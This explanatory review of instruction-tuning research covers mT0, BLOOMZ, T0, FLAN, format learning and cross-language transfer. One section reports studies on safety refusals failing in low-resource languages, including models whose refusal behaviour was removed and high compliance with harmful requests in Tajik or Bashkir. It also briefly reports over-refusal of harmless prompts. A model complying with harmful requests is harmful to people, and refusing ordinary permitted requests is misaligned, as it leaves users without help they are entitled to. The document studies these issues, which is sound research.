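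Muennighoff and colleagues give two reasons for mT0's lead. Its base model, mT5, is an encoder-decoder trained to fill in missing text, and it was pretrained on more tokens, 1 trillion compared with 366 billion for BLOOM. The difference is much larger relative to model size, at about 77 tokens per parameter for mT5 and about two for BLOOM.

The English experiments support the first reason more than the second. After tuning, the gap-filling encoder-decoder pretrained on 42 billion tokens scored 53.7 on T0's tests, while the ordinary decoder pretrained on 219 billion scored 52.1. Some of the lead may come from the encoder-decoder's larger size (11 billion parameters), since the team matched the models on computation, not size.

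More pretraining helped, but with diminishing returns. Doubling it from 84 to 168 billion tokens raised the tuned encoder-decoder's score from 56.5 to 60.6, while T0, whose base model was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, scored 62.5. Pretraining length could still be a reason for BLOOMZ's weakness, because the decoders in the main comparison were all trained on at least 35 tokens per parameter, more than BLOOM was.

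The choice of tests may also favor mT0. The gap-filling encoder-decoder beat the ordinary decoder by nine points on T0's tests but by less than one on the broader collection. Wang, Roberts and colleagues conclude that T0's tasks seem to suit encoder-decoders. The tests for mT0 and BLOOMZ share three task types with T0's tests, so mT0's lead might be smaller across a wider range of tasks.

### Can more tasks make up for a smaller model?

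In Super-NaturalInstructions, Wang and colleagues trained T5 models of different sizes and, separately, varied the number of training tasks. Their results allow a comparison between the value of extra tasks and that of extra parameters.

| T5 model | Training tasks | ROUGE-L on held-out English tasks |
|---|---|---|
| About 770 million parameters | 757 | 48.0 |
| 3 billion | 128 | 48.4 |
| 3 billion | 757 | 54.3 |
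| 11 billion | 757 | 62.0 |

The first two rows are almost equal. Training on about six times as many tasks made up for having about a quarter of the parameters.

With all 757 tasks, going from 770 million to 3 billion parameters added 6.3 points, roughly three per doubling in size. Going from 3 to 11 billion added 7.7, about four per doubling. Doubling the number of tasks added about 2.3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model. Doubling the model's size therefore helped more than doubling the number of tasks, at least within this range.

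A team writes a task only once, though, while a larger model costs more to run on every request. For a model that will answer millions of requests, collecting more tasks could be the cheaper way to gain the same few points.

The 770-million-parameter model beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and scored 45.0. A model far below FLAN's size threshold can therefore learn to handle new tasks in a format it was trained on. The comparison doesn't show that the smaller model is more capable in general, because GPT-3 had no instruction tuning and had not been trained on the benchmark's format.

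### Does the threshold hold for newer models?

FLAN's threshold still appears in teaching material. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) repeats the finding that instruction tuning hurt models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, along with the capacity explanation. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, describes instruction tuning as effective from 77 million to 540 billion parameters. Both texts rely on earlier experiments, so they add no new evidence about where a limit might be.

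*CLASS-IT* (2025) tests instruction tuning on very small models for BabyLM, a challenge to train models on about as much text as a child encounters. Instruction tuning helped somewhat, especially when the researchers then finetuned the models on a specific task. The improvement was less apparent in zero-shot tests, and the researchers suspect that training on conversation and factual questions may have reduced the models' general language ability.

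This resembles FLAN's result, but the cause could be different. The zero-shot tests measured knowledge of grammar and basic facts rather than instruction following, so they were poorly suited to detecting what tuning is supposed to teach. The training also covered only a couple of kinds of task, compared with dozens for FLAN. These models had been trained on very little text, which may have limited them as much as their size did.

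There is less evidence on small multilingual models. In 2025, Elshabrawy and colleagues tuned mDeBERTa, a multilingual model with only 276 million parameters, and it scored well above chance on XNLI. But it can't write answers, so its score is weak evidence of how small a multilingual model can be and still follow instructions by generating text.

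## What got worse or failed to carry over?

As BLOOMZ got better at choosing answers, it got worse at writing long text and code. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests in English may comply with most of them in another language, such as Tajik, although the gap is small in some newer models.

### Why did BLOOMZ's answers get shorter?

Muennighoff and colleagues found that validation accuracy on understanding tasks, where the model chooses an answer, kept rising during tuning. Validation BLEU scores on translation and summarization jumped at first, then fell as tuning continued.

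"Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning" attributes the models' short answers to the length of the answers they were trained on. Most tasks in xP3 involve single sentences, so tuning on billions of tokens taught the models to stop early. Even on a held-out task whose prompt asked for at least five search terms, the models sometimes gave fewer.

The loss function adds to the problem because it divides each token's loss by the length of its target. Suppose a batch has 99 one-token labels and one 200-token translation. The translation supplies two thirds of the target tokens but only 1% of the total weight, so the model gets little training in continuing past the first sentence.

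### How much coding ability did tuning cost?

Performance on HumanEval, a test of writing Python functions, drops by an amount that depends heavily on the tuning data. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

| Model | Parameters | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 15.52% | 32.20% | 55.45% |
| BLOOMZ | 176 billion | 12.06% | 26.53% | 48.44% |
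| BLOOMZ-P3 | 176 billion | 6.13% | 11.79% | 18.73% |
| BLOOM | 3 billion | 6.48% | 11.35% | 20.43% |

After tuning on P3, which contains no code, BLOOMZ-P3 was about as good at programming as an untuned model with less than a fiftieth of its parameters. BLOOMZ lost much less of its programming ability, probably because its tuning data, xP3, includes code, although xP3 also differs from P3 in its languages and other tasks.

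BLOOMZ's solutions average 144 characters, about 42% fewer than BLOOM's 247. (The paper's text gives the reduction as 70%, which is roughly how much longer BLOOM's solutions are.) The code answers in xP3 average 531 characters, so BLOOMZ must have learned to write short programs mostly from other tasks. Comments also fell from 0.69 per solution to 0.04. But a short program can be as correct as a long one, so brevity may explain only part of the lower pass rate.

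mT0 solved no HumanEval problems at all. Its base model, mT5, had no code in its pretraining, so mT0 met programming languages only during finetuning. This is the only test Muennighoff and colleagues ran on languages of that kind, and it suggests that a modest amount of finetuning can't replace pretraining, at least for code.

### Could the team repair the short answers?

Muennighoff and colleagues tried four fixes on a 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOMZ model. They tested the model on translating passages from MultiEURLEX, a collection of European Union laws, between English and French. The reference translations average 1,965 characters.

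| Version | BLEU | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tuning, 13 billion tokens | 0.00 | 122 |
| Stopping after 6 billion tokens | 0.00 | 155 |
| Equal weight for every token | 0.06 | 364 |
| Adding tasks with long answers (10% of the data) | 0.06 | 136 |
| Forcing at least 768 tokens of output | 9.05 | 3,072 |

The scores near zero say little about the quality of the translations. BLEU multiplies its score by a penalty when the output is shorter than the reference:

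$$\text{BP} = e^{\,1 - r/c}$$

Here $r$ is the length of the reference and $c$ is the length of the output. If average character counts stand in for word counts, a flawless 364-character translation would score only about 1.2 out of 100, and a flawless 122-character one would score almost zero. The first four versions failed because their outputs ended too early, regardless of quality.

To force a longer output, the team ignored the probability of the end-of-answer token until the model had written 768 tokens. This removes the length penalty, but the score of 9.05 is still poor. The output was about 50% longer than the reference, so some of it was probably padding. The fix suits a user who knows the answer should be long, but it would ruin the answer to a yes-or-no question.

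Equal weighting tripled output length but lowered accuracy on the understanding tasks by 10%, so the team left it out of the released models. They kept early stopping and the added long tasks, and recommend forcing a minimum length when users need long text.

### Does lighter tuning preserve more?

If finetuning overwrites abilities, changing fewer parameters might protect them. Muennighoff and colleagues tried this with multitask tuning of the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM, adjusting only its biases, the constants that the network adds at each step of its calculations. This version did 15 percentage points worse on average on the held-out tasks. They give no writing scores for it, so we don't know whether it protected the model's ability to write.

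Lighter tuning looks better in A, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation*, but that study is not multitask. The researchers trained a model on one English task at a time and tested the same task in other languages, covering more than 35 languages in all. They compared two ways of leaving the original parameters frozen:

- LoRA learns a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices. It replaces a matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices with far fewer entries than $W$.
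- Prefix tuning leaves the matrices alone and learns extra vectors that the model reads alongside the input. The team added ten to each of 30 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, or 1.23 million trainable numbers in a model of 8 billion.

| Test, averaged over languages | Untuned | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (accuracy) | 49.9 | 74.4 | 78.7 |
| XQuAD, finding answers in a passage (F1) | 65.0 | 74.1 | 78.1 |

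Prefix tuning outperformed LoRA even when LoRA had about 60 times as many trainable parameters. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, LoRA lowered the average score from 25.3 to 19.3, while prefix tuning raised it by about four points. LoRA also lowered the English score, from 50.4 to 36.8, so the decline was not just a failure to transfer to other languages. But prefix tuning also lowered mathematics scores in Swahili, Telugu and Bengali.

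Full finetuning did far worse on XQuAD, raising the English score from 79.3 to 84.7 but cutting the Chinese score from 59.5 to 12.7. The researchers suspect that the model forgot its other languages, but they had little computing power for adjusting the training settings and don't claim that full finetuning is inherently weaker. BLOOMZ-P3 improved in Chinese after English-only tuning, which supports their caution.

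*From Specialization to Generalization* studies multitask training on a single subject, harmful content. It combines 36 English datasets into 61 subtasks with about 650,000 examples. Training on all the examples lowered classification scores in other languages, while training on 1,000 per dataset could help.

"Full" training here means all the data, not all the parameters. The training used QLoRA, a memory-saving version of LoRA, so updating only a small number of parameters did not prevent the loss. Reducing the data to at most 36,000 examples, under 6% of the total, worked better.

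In English, similar training did carry over to new datasets. When the researchers left out each test dataset's training data in turn, the average score still rose from 50.4 without tuning to 56.4. In other languages, the fully trained model recognised harmless statements almost perfectly but was poor at recognising slurs, and it scored lowest in Arabic and Hindi. English examples can't teach a model another language's slurs, so there may have been little to transfer here.

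### Does refusal training in English hold in other languages?

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests after teaching it to follow instructions. This refusal training differs from FLAN's multitask tuning, but it raises the same question about transfer to other languages, because most of the data are in English. By one count, 113 of 144 public safety datasets contain only English.

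In early tests, safeguards carried over poorly to languages with little training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which a widely used model's safeguards failed on under 1% of unsafe prompts in English but 79% in these languages. In 2024, another team found that prompts in such languages were about three times as likely as those in well-resourced languages to produce harmful content, even when users weren't trying to get it.

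Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested English-only training most directly, in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They took versions of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed the refusal behaviour and trained them on pairs of answers to harmful requests, with a refusal marked as preferred and a harmful reply as rejected. One training set had 2,889 English pairs, and another had 2,889 pairs in each of 12 European languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

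| Model and test language | Original model | Refusal removed | Retrained in English | Retrained in 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, English | 0.60 | 74.71 | 0.94 | 1.21 |
| 8 billion, Slovenian | 33.65 | 58.21 | 2.09 | 1.82 |
| 8 billion, average of 12 | 10.25 | 59.38 | 2.52 | 3.52 |
| 70 billion, English | 3.29 | 81.14 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 70 billion, Slovenian | 7.43 | 73.29 | 19.80 | 1.47 |
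| 70 billion, average of 12 | 3.01 | 67.93 | 5.12 | 0.47 |

English training removed most of the harmful answers in every language, but the researchers conclude that it is not enough. That fits the results for the larger model, which still gave harmful answers to nearly a fifth of the Slovenian requests. The smaller model's results don't fit, because English-only training used a twelfth of the data and did slightly better on average than training in all 12 languages.

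The language of the replies may explain this. After English-only training, the share of the smaller model's answers that were in the same language as the question dropped by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, while the larger model almost always answered in the right language. A refusal in English still counts as safe, and Krasnodębska and colleagues note that making a small model answer in the user's language can make it less safe. Of the ordinary models they tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the most consistently safe, with at most 2% harmful answers, and it almost always refused with the same English sentence.

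Transfer might be harder in other settings than this experiment suggests. Meta had already given the original models safety training, so the retraining may have partly restored old behaviour, and the test requests came from the same process as the training requests. However, the models' scores on a multilingual set of exam questions barely changed, so they didn't succeed by refusing everything.

Among models as developers release them, the size of the gap depends on both the model and the language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports how often Qwen2.5-14B, an Alibaba model from 2024, complied with harmful requests:

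| Language | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| English | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% |
| Tajik | 92% |

Llama 3.1 8B had a much smaller gap than Qwen in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026). It gave unsafe answers to none of 75 English prompts but to 35 of 375 prompts (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The rates ranged only from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. The two models can't be fairly compared, because the prompts and most of the languages were different.

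Newer models can be more consistent. GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in all nine language configurations tested in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether English training carried over this well or OpenAI also trained refusal in the other languages. The paper notes that telling these apart would require a breakdown of the training data by language.

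*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) compared 14 models on English prompts and on a mixture of English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, scoring safety from 0 to 1. Two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had perfect scores only because a separate filter blocked every prompt before it reached the model, so their results don't measure transfer. The other 12 scored about 0.03 lower on average on the mixture than on English prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped the most, from 0.65 to 0.53. A quarter of the mixture was English, which implies a score of about 0.49 in the other three languages. All three have plenty of training text, so these results don't rule out much larger gaps in languages like Tajik.

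A model that gives few harmful answers can still fail by refusing harmless requests. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) used harmless requests that look dangerous to compare models with and without safety training. Safety training reduced usefulness more in most of the non-English languages than in English, and in many of those cases it also gave weaker protection.

*IndicSafe* (2026) found that, across 12 South Asian languages, some models refused too many harmless prompts in less common scripts, while others let unsafe answers through. Safety judgments on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. If agreement required all 12 languages to match, a single exception would count as disagreement, so any two languages could still agree most of the time.

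## Why would training on some English tasks help with other tasks and languages?

Instruction tuning probably helps with other tasks and languages mostly by bringing out abilities that the base model gained in pretraining, some of which it uses in more than one language. The model also learns what an answer should look like, which accounts for part of the improvement, and for most of it on some benchmarks. It is less clear how much of the improvement depends on the model understanding its instructions, and how much on the held-out tasks resembling the training tasks.

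| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model learns to read instructions | Misleading or meaningless instructions should lower its scores |
| The model learns answer formats and permitted labels | Guessing among the permitted labels should score almost as well |
| The held-out tasks resemble training tasks | Removing the most similar training tasks should remove the gain |
| Tuning brings out abilities gained in pretraining | The base model should show signs of the ability before tuning, and very little tuning should be enough |
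| Languages share internal representations | English training should change parts of the model that other languages also use |

Researchers who built the best-known models took different positions on this question. Wei and colleagues credit learning to follow instructions. They expected a model trained on tasks described by instructions to learn to follow instructions in general, including those for new tasks. Webson and colleagues remain "agnostic" about why prompts help, and claim only that prompts are a natural format for training on many tasks at once.

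Sutawika and colleagues conjecture that their models learn capabilities that are "both task- and language-agnostic". This conjecture describes what the models might have learned more than how they learned it, and it fits several of the explanations in the table.

### Do the models understand their instructions?

The T0 team was cautious partly because of an experiment by one of its own members. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for NLI, many of them deliberately bad. They used these to test T0 and T0++, the version trained on more datasets, on RTE. The table shows whether proper instructions gave significantly better zero-shot accuracy than each kind of bad template.

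| Bad template | Example | T0, 3 billion | T0, 11 billion | T0++, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a related task | "Can that be paraphrased as" | No | No | Yes |
| Asks for an unrelated task | "is this a sports news?" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No added text | Premise and hypothesis only | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For the smallest model, almost any text around the two sentences worked about as well as a proper instruction. The larger model was more sensitive to the instruction's meaning, and T0++ was even more sensitive. This suggests that models can learn to use the meaning of instructions if they are large enough and trained on enough datasets.

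However, T0++ did surprisingly well with some bad templates. It scored 78% on RTE when the question was whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as when the question was whether the hypothesis was justified. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that followed the grammar template literally would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ also scored 72% when a complaint about Middle English inflections replaced the instruction.

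This doesn't prove that T0++ can't interpret instructions. Its training prompts always suited their data, so the instruction never conflicted with what the two sentences suggested. Webson and Pavlick reject the possibility that models simply ignore instructions, because different kinds of template gave consistently different results. A model could still give instructions some weight but give other clues more when they conflict.

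The permitted answers were one such clue. In another experiment, Webson and Pavlick trained models on a few labelled NLI examples and varied the words that stood for each label. After 32 examples, the median accuracy of ALBERT, a small model without instruction tuning, was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant entailment than when "no" did. The smaller T0 learned faster with an absurd question (whether the paragraph starts with "the") and the answers "yes" and "no" than with a proper NLI question and the answers "cat" and "dog".

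These results make it more likely that BLOOMZ did badly on translated NLI prompts partly because the answer words were no longer in English.

### How much comes from learning the answer format?

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) altered the instructions during training as well as testing. They tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on Super-NaturalInstructions, whose prompts normally contain a task definition and worked examples. In one experiment, they reduced the definitions of classification tasks to a list of permitted labels and deleted the definitions of writing tasks. In another, they kept the definitions but trained the model on worked examples whose answers were wrong but in the right format.

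The model did almost as well with stripped definitions as with full ones. Wrong examples also worked almost as well as correct ones when there were at most 50 training items per task, but correct examples had a slight advantage with 200 or more. Kung and Peng conclude that much of the improvement may come from superficial patterns, such as the form of the answers.

In each experiment, though, the model could have learned what the task was from the part of the prompt left intact. The prompts with stripped definitions still had two correct worked examples, and the prompts with wrong examples still had a full definition. The meaning of a definition does seem to matter when nothing else in the prompt identifies the task, since training on definitions worked better than training on short labels when Wang and colleagues tested with definitions alone.

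The worked examples in the test prompts also affected the tuned models' answers. When Kung and Peng put wrong examples in these prompts, every version scored lower, including the one trained on wrong examples.

Their strongest evidence for the format explanation is a comparison with random guessing. They counted the share of classification answers that exactly matched the reference.

| System | Exact matches |
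|---|---|
| T5, without instruction tuning | 12.8% |
| Random guessing among the permitted labels | 42.6% |
| T5, tuned on one item per task | 43% |
| T5, tuned on 200 items per task | 52% |

Before tuning, only 27% of T5's answers were permitted labels. Training on a single item from each task raised this to 97%. Guessing among the permitted labels would account for about three quarters of the gain from 12.8% to 52%. Most of the improvement on these tasks could therefore come from learning to give a valid answer, though this wouldn't explain the other nine points.

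Format also helps explain why T0 barely beat an untuned T5 on Super-NaturalInstructions. Kung and Peng found that only 65% of T0's answers on classification tasks were permitted labels. When they forced it to choose a permitted label, its accuracy rose from 34.0% to 51.3%, above the 47.1% of a small Tk-Instruct model under the same rule. T0's original score had understated its ability at classification, but it was still far behind on the writing tasks, where this fix doesn't apply.

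The format explanation fits the main T0 and BLOOMZ results much less well. Rank classification already restricts every model to the permitted answers, so a model that had learned only the format would score at chance, whereas T0 scored far above chance on RTE. At most, tuning might have corrected a bias toward one label regardless of the input, but this would raise accuracy only if the model could already distinguish pairs in which the first sentence entails the second from pairs in which it doesn't.

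Models trained on a wider range of requests may also depend more on definitions. Kung and Peng tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, without further training. Removing the definitions lowered its score on writing tasks from 44.4 to 34.8. On classification tasks, where the labels were kept, its score fell by only 3.4 points.

### Did the held-out tasks resemble the training tasks?

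A model might improve on NLI because it was trained on a similar task, such as paraphrase detection. Wei and colleagues therefore removed paraphrase datasets from FLAN's training data before testing NLI, but T0's training data included them.

Webson and colleagues defend this choice with two arguments. First, paraphrase requires entailment in both directions, and when one of them read through ANLI and RTE, almost none of the entailed pairs were also paraphrases. Second, they cite a 2020 finding that training a model on paraphrase data before RTE made it worse at RTE.

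Neither argument is conclusive. A model that has learned to detect when two sentences agree could use that skill for both paraphrase identification and NLI, even if few sentence pairs count as both paraphrase and entailment. The 2020 experiment tested models only after they had also trained on RTE, an NLI dataset, so it doesn't show whether paraphrase training helps a model that has never trained on NLI.

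The larger T0 may treat entailment and paraphrase as nearly the same question. In a sample of 30 RTE items, Webson and Pavlick found 17 entailments but only one paraphrase. When asked "Can that be paraphrased as", a model that applied a strict definition of paraphrase would answer "no" almost every time and score close to chance. Yet the larger T0 did about as well with this kind of template as with proper NLI instructions.

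FLAN's average on NLI rose by about nine points without any training on paraphrase tasks, so such training isn't necessary for improvement. This is the best evidence that resemblance between training and test tasks doesn't fully explain the gains. The T0 paper doesn't include a version trained without paraphrase data, so it can't show how much of T0's larger gains on some NLI datasets came from that data.

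The T0 team was more cautious about sentence completion and held it out of training along with NLI. SWAG, an early sentence-completion dataset, had been proposed as a test of "commonsense inference" to supplement NLI. Most NLI datasets don't clearly separate what follows logically from what a reader would reasonably assume, so choosing a plausible ending can be hard to distinguish from judging an entailment.

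The T0 team also acknowledges that some question-answering datasets in the training mixture may contain entailment or coreference questions. ReCoRD, for instance, is classified as a reading-comprehension dataset, but every question requires working out what a blank refers to. The team left ReCoRD out of training but couldn't inspect every other dataset for similar cases.

Similarity between training and test tasks probably matters in general, since Zhang and colleagues' string-replacement models failed on kinds of rules they hadn't been trained on. But it is unlikely to explain T0's success on logic-grid puzzles.

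### Could the test items have leaked into pretraining?

Webson and colleagues also checked whether the test items themselves were in the pretraining data of T0's base model. They searched C4, the web text used to pretrain T5, for exact matches with 16-token pieces of the test items, then inspected the matches by hand.

| Test text | Items with a match | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI premises | 337 of 1,000 | 33.7% |
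| ANLI hypotheses | 6 of 1,000 | 0.6% |
| RTE premises | 329 of 3,000 | 11.0% |
| RTE hypotheses | 156 of 3,000 | 5.2% |
| HellaSwag | 912 of 10,000 | 9.1% |
| StoryCloze | 3 of 1,871 | 0.2% |
| Winogrande | 0 of 1,767 | 0% |

Many NLI premises come from the web, so matches there are unsurprising, and they don't reveal the answers. The RTE hypotheses with matches are mostly short facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and knowing that a hypothesis is true could help a model guess that the premise entails it. HellaSwag is more worrying because the correct ending comes from the same web page as the opening. Yet with its ordinary prompts, T0 gained less than six points on HellaSwag, compared with 46 on StoryCloze, which had hardly any matches.

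The untuned T5 was pretrained on the same web text and still scored close to chance on most of these datasets, so memorising leaked items can't by itself explain the improvement from tuning.

The search couldn't find reworded copies of test items and didn't cover other examples of the same tasks. Webson and colleagues suspect that such examples account for much of a language model's ability to handle new tasks.

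### Had the base model already learned the skills?

If pretraining supplies most of the ability, even crude forms of tuning might bring it out. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested several on Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. OLMo-7B's developers had not intentionally included any instruction data in its pretraining text.

In the simplest experiment, they trained the models on only the answers from LIMA, a set of about 1,000 requests with answers. In others, they trained each model on a single narrow task. They then gave the models AlpacaEval, a set of varied open-ended requests, and had a language model compare their answers with those of the same base model tuned on both the requests and answers in LIMA. A win rate of 50% would mean that the two were equally good.

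| Training | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA answers without the requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems from their titles | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes from the name of the dish | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games from the players' ratings | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on answers alone, without the requests, came close to ordinary instruction tuning. The base models must therefore have already learned much about which answers go with which requests.

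Hewitt and colleagues checked this directly. They measured how often a model gives the right answer $y$ to a request $x$ a higher probability than $y'$, a good answer to some other request:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) > p_\theta(y' \mid x)$$

The untuned Llama 2 did so 80.4% of the time and the tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo, the rates were 74.5% and 74.3%. Tuning didn't improve this ability, so it must have made good answers of any kind more likely than the other text a base model might write.

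Even training was not strictly necessary. Hewitt and colleagues wrote three simple rules and multiplied the resulting probabilities by those of the untuned Llama 2:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $w$ is the next token, $x$ is the text so far, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The rules make the model more likely to stop as its answer gets longer, discourage repetition, and raise or lower the probability of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. The combination won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as the best narrow training. Removing any one rule lowered this to between 10% and 16%.

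Finetuning doesn't always bring out instruction following. In the one exception, models trained on chess games answered almost every request with more chess moves. The researchers suspect this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways.

These experiments used chat requests, and a model can write a sensible recipe without being any better at NLI. FLAN's ablation without instructions showed no average improvement on held-out tasks. Hewitt and colleagues removed the whole input but kept long answers that showed the model how a reply should read, while FLAN's ablation removed only the instruction and kept the input. Many of its answers were also single labels, which teach a model little by themselves.

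FLAN's other results support the pretraining explanation for some tasks but not all. Worked examples alone brought LaMDA-PT up to FLAN's level on sentiment and on translation into English, but not on ANLI. On ANLI, tuning seems to have added an ability, or at least made an existing one much easier to use.

Pretraining isn't always necessary. GPT-2 models that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch learned to follow new rules, though those rules were far simpler than a task like natural language inference (NLI).

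### Do languages use the same parts of the model?

Transfer from English to Spanish needs a separate explanation. One possibility is that a multilingual model uses some of the same internal components for both languages, so changes from English training affect both.

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, looked for such components in five model families, including BLOOM, Llama and Qwen. They studied how the models make a verb agree with its subject ("I speak", "she speaks") in 29 languages.

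Their method, activation patching, compares two prompts that differ only in the pronoun. The researchers run the model on the second prompt but replace the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between words, with its output from the first. If the model now leans towards the verb form that suits the first prompt, that head helps with agreement. They measure the effect as

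$$M = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{second}}}{\Delta_{\text{first}} - \Delta_{\text{second}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is how strongly the model prefers the first prompt's verb ending to the second's. A score of 0 means that the head made no difference, and a score of 1 means that it restored the preference completely. Scoring every head gives a map for each language, and the researchers then compared the maps.

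Languages whose verbs change with the subject had similar maps, and the shared heads tended to attend to the same parts of the prompt. Languages with little or no agreement, such as Chinese, were less similar. English was in between, and its maps were closer to those of the other conjugating languages when the verb had to change, as in "she speaks", than when it didn't.

This suggests that sharing depends on whether two languages need the same operation, not just on whether the model knows both. That would fit the uneven results for BLOOMZ-P3, whose English training helped a lot with sentence completion in other languages but barely with pronouns. The comparison is loose, though, because verb agreement is far simpler than either task. Gidi and colleagues analyzed only prompts that the model answered correctly, so their results can't show how much a language shares with others when the model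 handles it badly.

Gidi and colleagues cite earlier studies that found partly shared structure for meaning, factual recall and safety-related behavior, and others that found neurons specific to one language.

Most of their analysis concerns finished models, but an appendix compares five base models with their instruction-tuned versions, including BLOOM and BLOOMZ at 1.7 billion parameters. Tuning left the similarity between languages largely unchanged. This fits the idea that pretraining creates the shared components and tuning then uses them.

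This evidence doesn't show that the shared components carry the benefit from English to other languages. BLOOMZ was trained on 46 languages, so comparing it with BLOOM doesn't test English-only tuning. Tuning could also improve NLI through components unrelated to verb agreement. *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data* (2025) notes that it is still unclear how transfer works during multilingual tuning, and that most earlier studies looked at overall results rather than individual tasks and languages.

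### Which explanations can be true together?

The pretraining and shared-representation explanations support each other. If pretraining gives a model an ability it can use in several languages, English tuning could make that ability easier to use in all of them. The model may also learn the answer format, which matters most when it has to write its own answer.

It is harder to tell how much of the remaining improvement on a task like NLI comes from learning to read instructions and how much from practising similar tasks. Both could contribute, but the two explanations predict different results when the training data changes. A good test would finetune copies of one multilingual base model on different versions of P3 and evaluate them with rank classification, so that learning the answer format alone couldn't raise the score.

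| Change to the training data | If reading instructions matters most | If similar practice matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Swap instructions between datasets that have the same answer words | The gain on NLI shrinks | The gain on NLI mostly remains |
| Remove every task that involves comparing two sentences | The gain on NLI mostly remains | The gain on NLI shrinks |

The test prompts should include pairs of opposite questions about the same sentences, such as whether the hypothesis follows from the premise and whether it fails to follow. These pairs test whether a model uses the instruction, because a model that only detects whether the two sentences agree would give the same answer to both questions.

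Testing the shared-representation explanation would require comparing the model's internals before and after English-only tuning, for example in BLOOM and BLOOMZ-P3. Researchers could find the components whose changes produce the gain on English sentence completion, restore only those to their original values, and test the model again in Spanish and Swahili. If the gains in those languages disappeared along with the English one, English training would have worked through shared components. If they remained, it must have helped in Spanish and Swahili some other way.
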